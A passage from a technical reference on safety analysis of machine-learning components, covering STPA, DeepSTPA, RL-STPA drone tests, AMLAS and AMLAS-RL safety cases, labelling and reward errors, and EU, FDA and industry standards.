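| Missing | No braking for a person in the lane | No rule for people sitting on the road | No penalty for frightening pedestrians |
| Present but unsafe | Hard braking on an empty road | A rule for city data, applied to highway data | A lane-change penalty that discourages avoiding a pedestrian |
| Wrong time or order | Braking starts too late | A new rule arrives after most of the labelling | Engineers update the reward model after the robot has learned to speed |
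| Too short or too long | The brakes release before the truck stops | Audits end after the first batches | A small starting penalty stays in place |

STPA is well suited to the case of the man sitting on the road. The team asks how the truck could fail to brake for him, and can trace the answer back through the detector and its labels to a missing rule. They do not need to find a person or part that failed.

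The control diagram also shows where feedback is missing. One of the 18 error types that Saeeda and colleagues found is that annotators never learn of their recurring mistakes. In a diagram of the labelling work, this appears as a missing arrow from the auditors to the annotators, whereas an FMEA includes it only if someone thinks to list it as a failure of some step.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) examines how easily engineers can apply STPA to AI systems. It argues that separate analyses of the model, the developers and the users can miss hazards that arise from their interaction.

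Most published applications of STPA have not extended the diagram to development. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. According to their table, only 2 modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. The analyses in the other 29 could show that a detector might miss a person, but their diagrams left out the people whose labelling rules might have caused the miss.

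### Development as a control loop

The researchers' own version, DeepSTPA, adds the development stages and the layers of the neural network to the diagram. For supervised learning, the stages are data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. For reinforcement learning, the first stage is preparing the environment instead of the data. A developer designs the simulated scenarios and the reward function, and both pass to the training stage.

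DeepSTPA is illustrated with an automatic emergency brake whose software learned from rewards. An ordinary STPA finds that this software may fail to give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA traces this failure back to an unsafe action by the developer, "incomplete reward function design". The developer might leave out a secondary goal, and the trained brake would ignore it. Another unsafe action is choosing the wrong training settings.

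The example is less thorough about remedies. The researchers derive causes and requirements in detail only for a different problem, an error in the network's estimate of future reward. One remedy they suggest is reward shaping, which also needs a safety analysis because it can change which policy is best, as an earlier section explained. They give no specific requirement for the incomplete reward, such as a comparison with experts' choices.

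The researchers rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as more complex and expensive. The first rating is plausible, because a larger diagram will contain more possible errors, but it is the inventors' own judgement. They did not have separate teams analyse the same system with each method and compare the results. For a company with few safety experts, modelling the labelling and reward stages may be worthwhile even if the model leaves out the layers of the network. A team can change a labelling rule or a penalty directly, whereas the significance of a single layer is much harder to judge.

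### Testing a trained policy phase by phase

DeepSTPA still relies on people to imagine what a bad reward might do. In *RL-STPA* (2026), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues look for unsafe actions by testing a trained policy. Engineers cannot read a neural network's reasons for an action, so the researchers divide the mission into phases and test each separately. They disturb the policy with wind, sensor noise or delays, examine the failures, and then change the training or the reward. They repeat this until the policy meets the safety criteria.

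They demonstrated this on a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and put the package within half a metre of its target. They trained one policy for the whole mission over 20 million time steps. Then they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance, in which the drone has to get past a tree:

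| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees close together and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. In wind, the drone sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

The evidence does not support the researchers' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of the same size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Even with one tree and no wind, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, which broke the first safety constraint they had set. "Success" in the table means getting past the tree, so a successful flight can still violate the distance limit.

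The number of flights is also small. The researchers used 20 flights for the calm baseline, and the percentages in the table are consistent with 20 at each wind speed. If all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, or as high as 22% if 19 succeed.

To judge this phase separately from the rest of the mission, the researchers used a penalty for flying too close:

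$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{min}} - d}{d_{\text{min}}}$$

Here *d* is the distance that the drone's lidar measures and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the minimum distance. With a minimum of 0.25 metres, the penalty is −3 at 0.1 metres and −5 on contact. At 0.5 metres, the formula would give a reward of +5, and the reward would keep growing with distance, so engineers have to apply the formula only below the minimum.

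The researchers then added a penalty for flying too close to the reward and planned to train the drone for a further 3 million steps at each wind level. They leave the results for a later paper, so it is not yet known whether these changes made the drone safer. The second round of tests would need new obstacles and wind patterns.

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot give a formal guarantee. Perturbation tests can miss rare failures, and a simulator can leave out hazards that exist in a real forest. The method also depends on experts to divide the mission into sensible phases. Its main contribution to reward design is a routine engineers can use to turn an observed failure into a change in the reward, though the routine does not ensure that the change is correct.

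### A safety case built in stages

Finding hazards does not by itself show that a system is acceptably safe. For that, developers need a safety case, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes how to build one while developing a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

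1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Translate these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Have it verified with data that the developers have not seen.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument. The third, for example, produces the claim that the data are sufficient, supported by the data requirements and the results of checking them. If verification fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. Paterson and colleagues give the example of changing the model's requirements and then collecting more data.

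Labels belong to the third stage, under accuracy, which is one of four properties of data along with relevance, completeness and balance. An accuracy requirement can settle details that annotators would otherwise decide for themselves. In one example, annotators record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the road. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adds a medical example, in which at least three experts check each image of a skin lesion and label it as cancerous if in doubt. The rule is meant to reduce missed cancers, even though it causes more false alarms.

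To show why labels matter, Hawkins and colleagues cite Krause and colleagues' study of retinal photographs, in which the same model had 30% fewer errors with adjudicated labels than with majority-vote labels.

The guidance distinguishes requirements, which contain the word "shall", from notes, which only clarify. Developers must specify how accurate their data need to be and check the labels against the ground truth, but the advice to develop and document a consistent labelling process is in a note. A team could therefore meet every requirement and still give the labelling process little attention. To support a claim of accuracy, the guidance suggests examining how people produced the data, having experts check a sample, and using varied sources to avoid systematic errors. Of these, only using varied sources is likely to reveal a mistake that the annotators and the experts share.

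### The reinforcement learning version

AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, but a team that trains a policy with reinforcement learning has no fixed data set to check. The 2025 adaptation, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages, but the third now produces plans instead of data sets. Developers write one plan for training and another for their own tests, and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. The four properties now apply to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce real physics accurately and cover the places where the vehicle will work.

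The reward function comes in the fourth stage, when engineers build and train the model. The paper recommends recording the function in the development log because it is important. But the paper also tells teams to assume that reward shows very little about behaviour, beyond whether the agent is learning and whether learning has levelled off. Evidence of safety has to come from tests of the requirements.

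The paper applied all this to the simulated delivery vehicle from the earlier section on rewards. The vehicle's limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones had come from a HAZOP.

| | Required | Developers' test | General verification | Start near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
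| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

For the last column, the verification team built a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 simulated missions, and software calculated the results from that model.

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and the paper recommends returning to the third stage. This is a good result for the method, because the developers' random tests had not revealed the problem. It also supports keeping the verification plan secret, since the developers could not prepare for this test.

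The other columns are less reassuring than they seem, because a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57%. If the true rate were exactly 60.2%, the developers would need about 160,000 trials to show that it was above 60%. The 57.6% comes from only 250 trials and could also be due to chance, so the time in unsafe zones is stronger evidence of a problem.

Formal checks need reviewing as much as rewards do. In the paper, outcome 2 is a collision and outcome 3 is reaching the goal, but the printed formulas for the model checker require outcome 2 in at least 60% of missions and outcome 3 in at most 10%. Under these formulas, a vehicle could pass only by crashing in most missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably only in the text.

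A safety judgement that ignores the reward may still not be independent of it, because the reward and the verification model use the same distance to determine whether the vehicle is in an unsafe zone.

### One step or two

The two versions of AMLAS put labels and rewards in different stages, but the 2026 FMEA puts them in the same step. This difference affects who looks for errors and when.

Separate stages for labels and rewards fit the way many teams work. Annotators and data engineers usually finish the labels before training, while the engineers who train a policy may change its reward many times. Labels and rewards also need different checks. An expert can relabel an image and compare the answers, but a penalty of 1.6 per step has no correct value to compare it with, so an auditor has to judge it by the behaviour it produces.

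Labelling errors and reward errors also spread differently. A wrong labelling rule can corrupt both training and the evidence of safety. AMLAS-RL keeps the reward out of that evidence, so a bad reward can harm the policy without distorting its safety test results, provided the tests use independent measurements. This is a strong argument for separating the two, and a team that uses the joint FMEA step should also keep the reward out of its safety evidence.

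The case for a joint step is strongest when people's judgements become the reward. In a reward model fitted to comparisons, people's choices are labels, so they belong to data management under AMLAS, while the reward belongs to model learning. Suppose the faster robot in every pair was also the more careful one. People could choose correctly and the model could fit their choices, with no obvious mistake at either stage, and the reward might still favour speed alone. A team that examines the whole path from comparison to reward is more likely to notice that speed and care always occurred together.

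AMLAS-RL notes that its third and fourth stages overlap, because the reward influences where an agent explores and therefore what experience it learns from. The paper lists this connection as future work.

Separate stages seem adequate for a detector trained on bounding boxes or a policy trained on a short reward formula, as long as someone is responsible for each stage. Learned rewards need a joint analysis. Teams can combine the two approaches by listing label and reward failures in one FMEA and using its results as evidence in the relevant stages of the safety case.

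### What the law requires

None of these methods is compulsory in itself. The most direct legal requirement on labels is in Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also manage how they prepare the data, including annotation and labelling.

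It sets no maximum error rate, so a provider has to justify why a rate of, for example, 1% is low enough for its use.

Article 10 does not mention rewards. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which probably covers the experience an agent collects in a simulator. But "free of errors" is difficult to apply to rewards, because a program can calculate a reward exactly as specified even when its author chose the wrong thing to reward.

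These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, trucks or aircraft, because they have their own EU approval laws. This includes the driverless truck in this reference, even after the new dates. The European Commission must still take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under those approval laws.

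US law requires many medical devices to have authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA's guidance on testing them is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it needs another way to convince the agency. The guidance uses the term "reference standard" for the answers that count as correct in a test. The January 2025 draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* recommends that manufacturers explain how they established these answers. If clinicians provided them, the manufacturer should describe how it collected and combined their judgements and how much those judgements varied. This would make it harder to present a majority vote as unanimous.

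### Voluntary standards and aviation guidance

Standards bodies and industry have written several documents for automated vehicles and other safety-critical systems. Contracts may require companies to follow them, and courts or regulators may treat them as evidence of good practice, but the documents are not laws.

| Document | Type | Content relevant to labels or training |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | International standard for road vehicles | Weaknesses in the specification of machine learning and in its measurement data |
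| UL 4600 | Standard for the safety of autonomous products | "Acceptable data" for training, verification and validation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Publicly available specification on AI in road vehicles | A lifecycle for data sets, with a safety analysis |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Technical specification for automated driving | Design, verification and validation of the whole driving system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Technical report on AI and functional safety | Description of methods and risks, without binding requirements |

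ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. A detector that has learned from a guideline with a gap fits this description. Schmitt and colleagues point out that Annex D of the standard calls for an analysis of the offline training process, meaning training before the vehicle goes into service. They also cite clause 8.5.3 of UL 4600, on acceptable data. Both documents therefore give safety engineers a reason to examine labels. Someone still has to decide what "acceptable" means for a particular data set, and an FMEA or a data hazard analysis can help with that.

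ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to the idea of a separate safety analysis for ground truth. It treats a data set as something developers specify, design, verify and maintain, much as they do software. ISO and IEC have also begun work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that is meant to set requirements.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes voluntary guidance on data for many industries. The guidance's foreword lists bias, poisoning (deliberate tampering) and omission as problems in machine learning data. An unlabelled pedestrian is an omission that is easy to overlook, because the person is present in the image and missing only from the labels.

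Conventional aviation standards offer little help with labels or rewards. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has no guidance for machine learning, according to a 2021 SAE International report quoted by Carter and colleagues. To try to fill this gap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper, whose second issue, from 2024, sets objectives for the quality of data and labels in supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA left reinforcement learning for later, so a company that trained a flight controller with rewards would have to agree with the agency on what evidence to provide.
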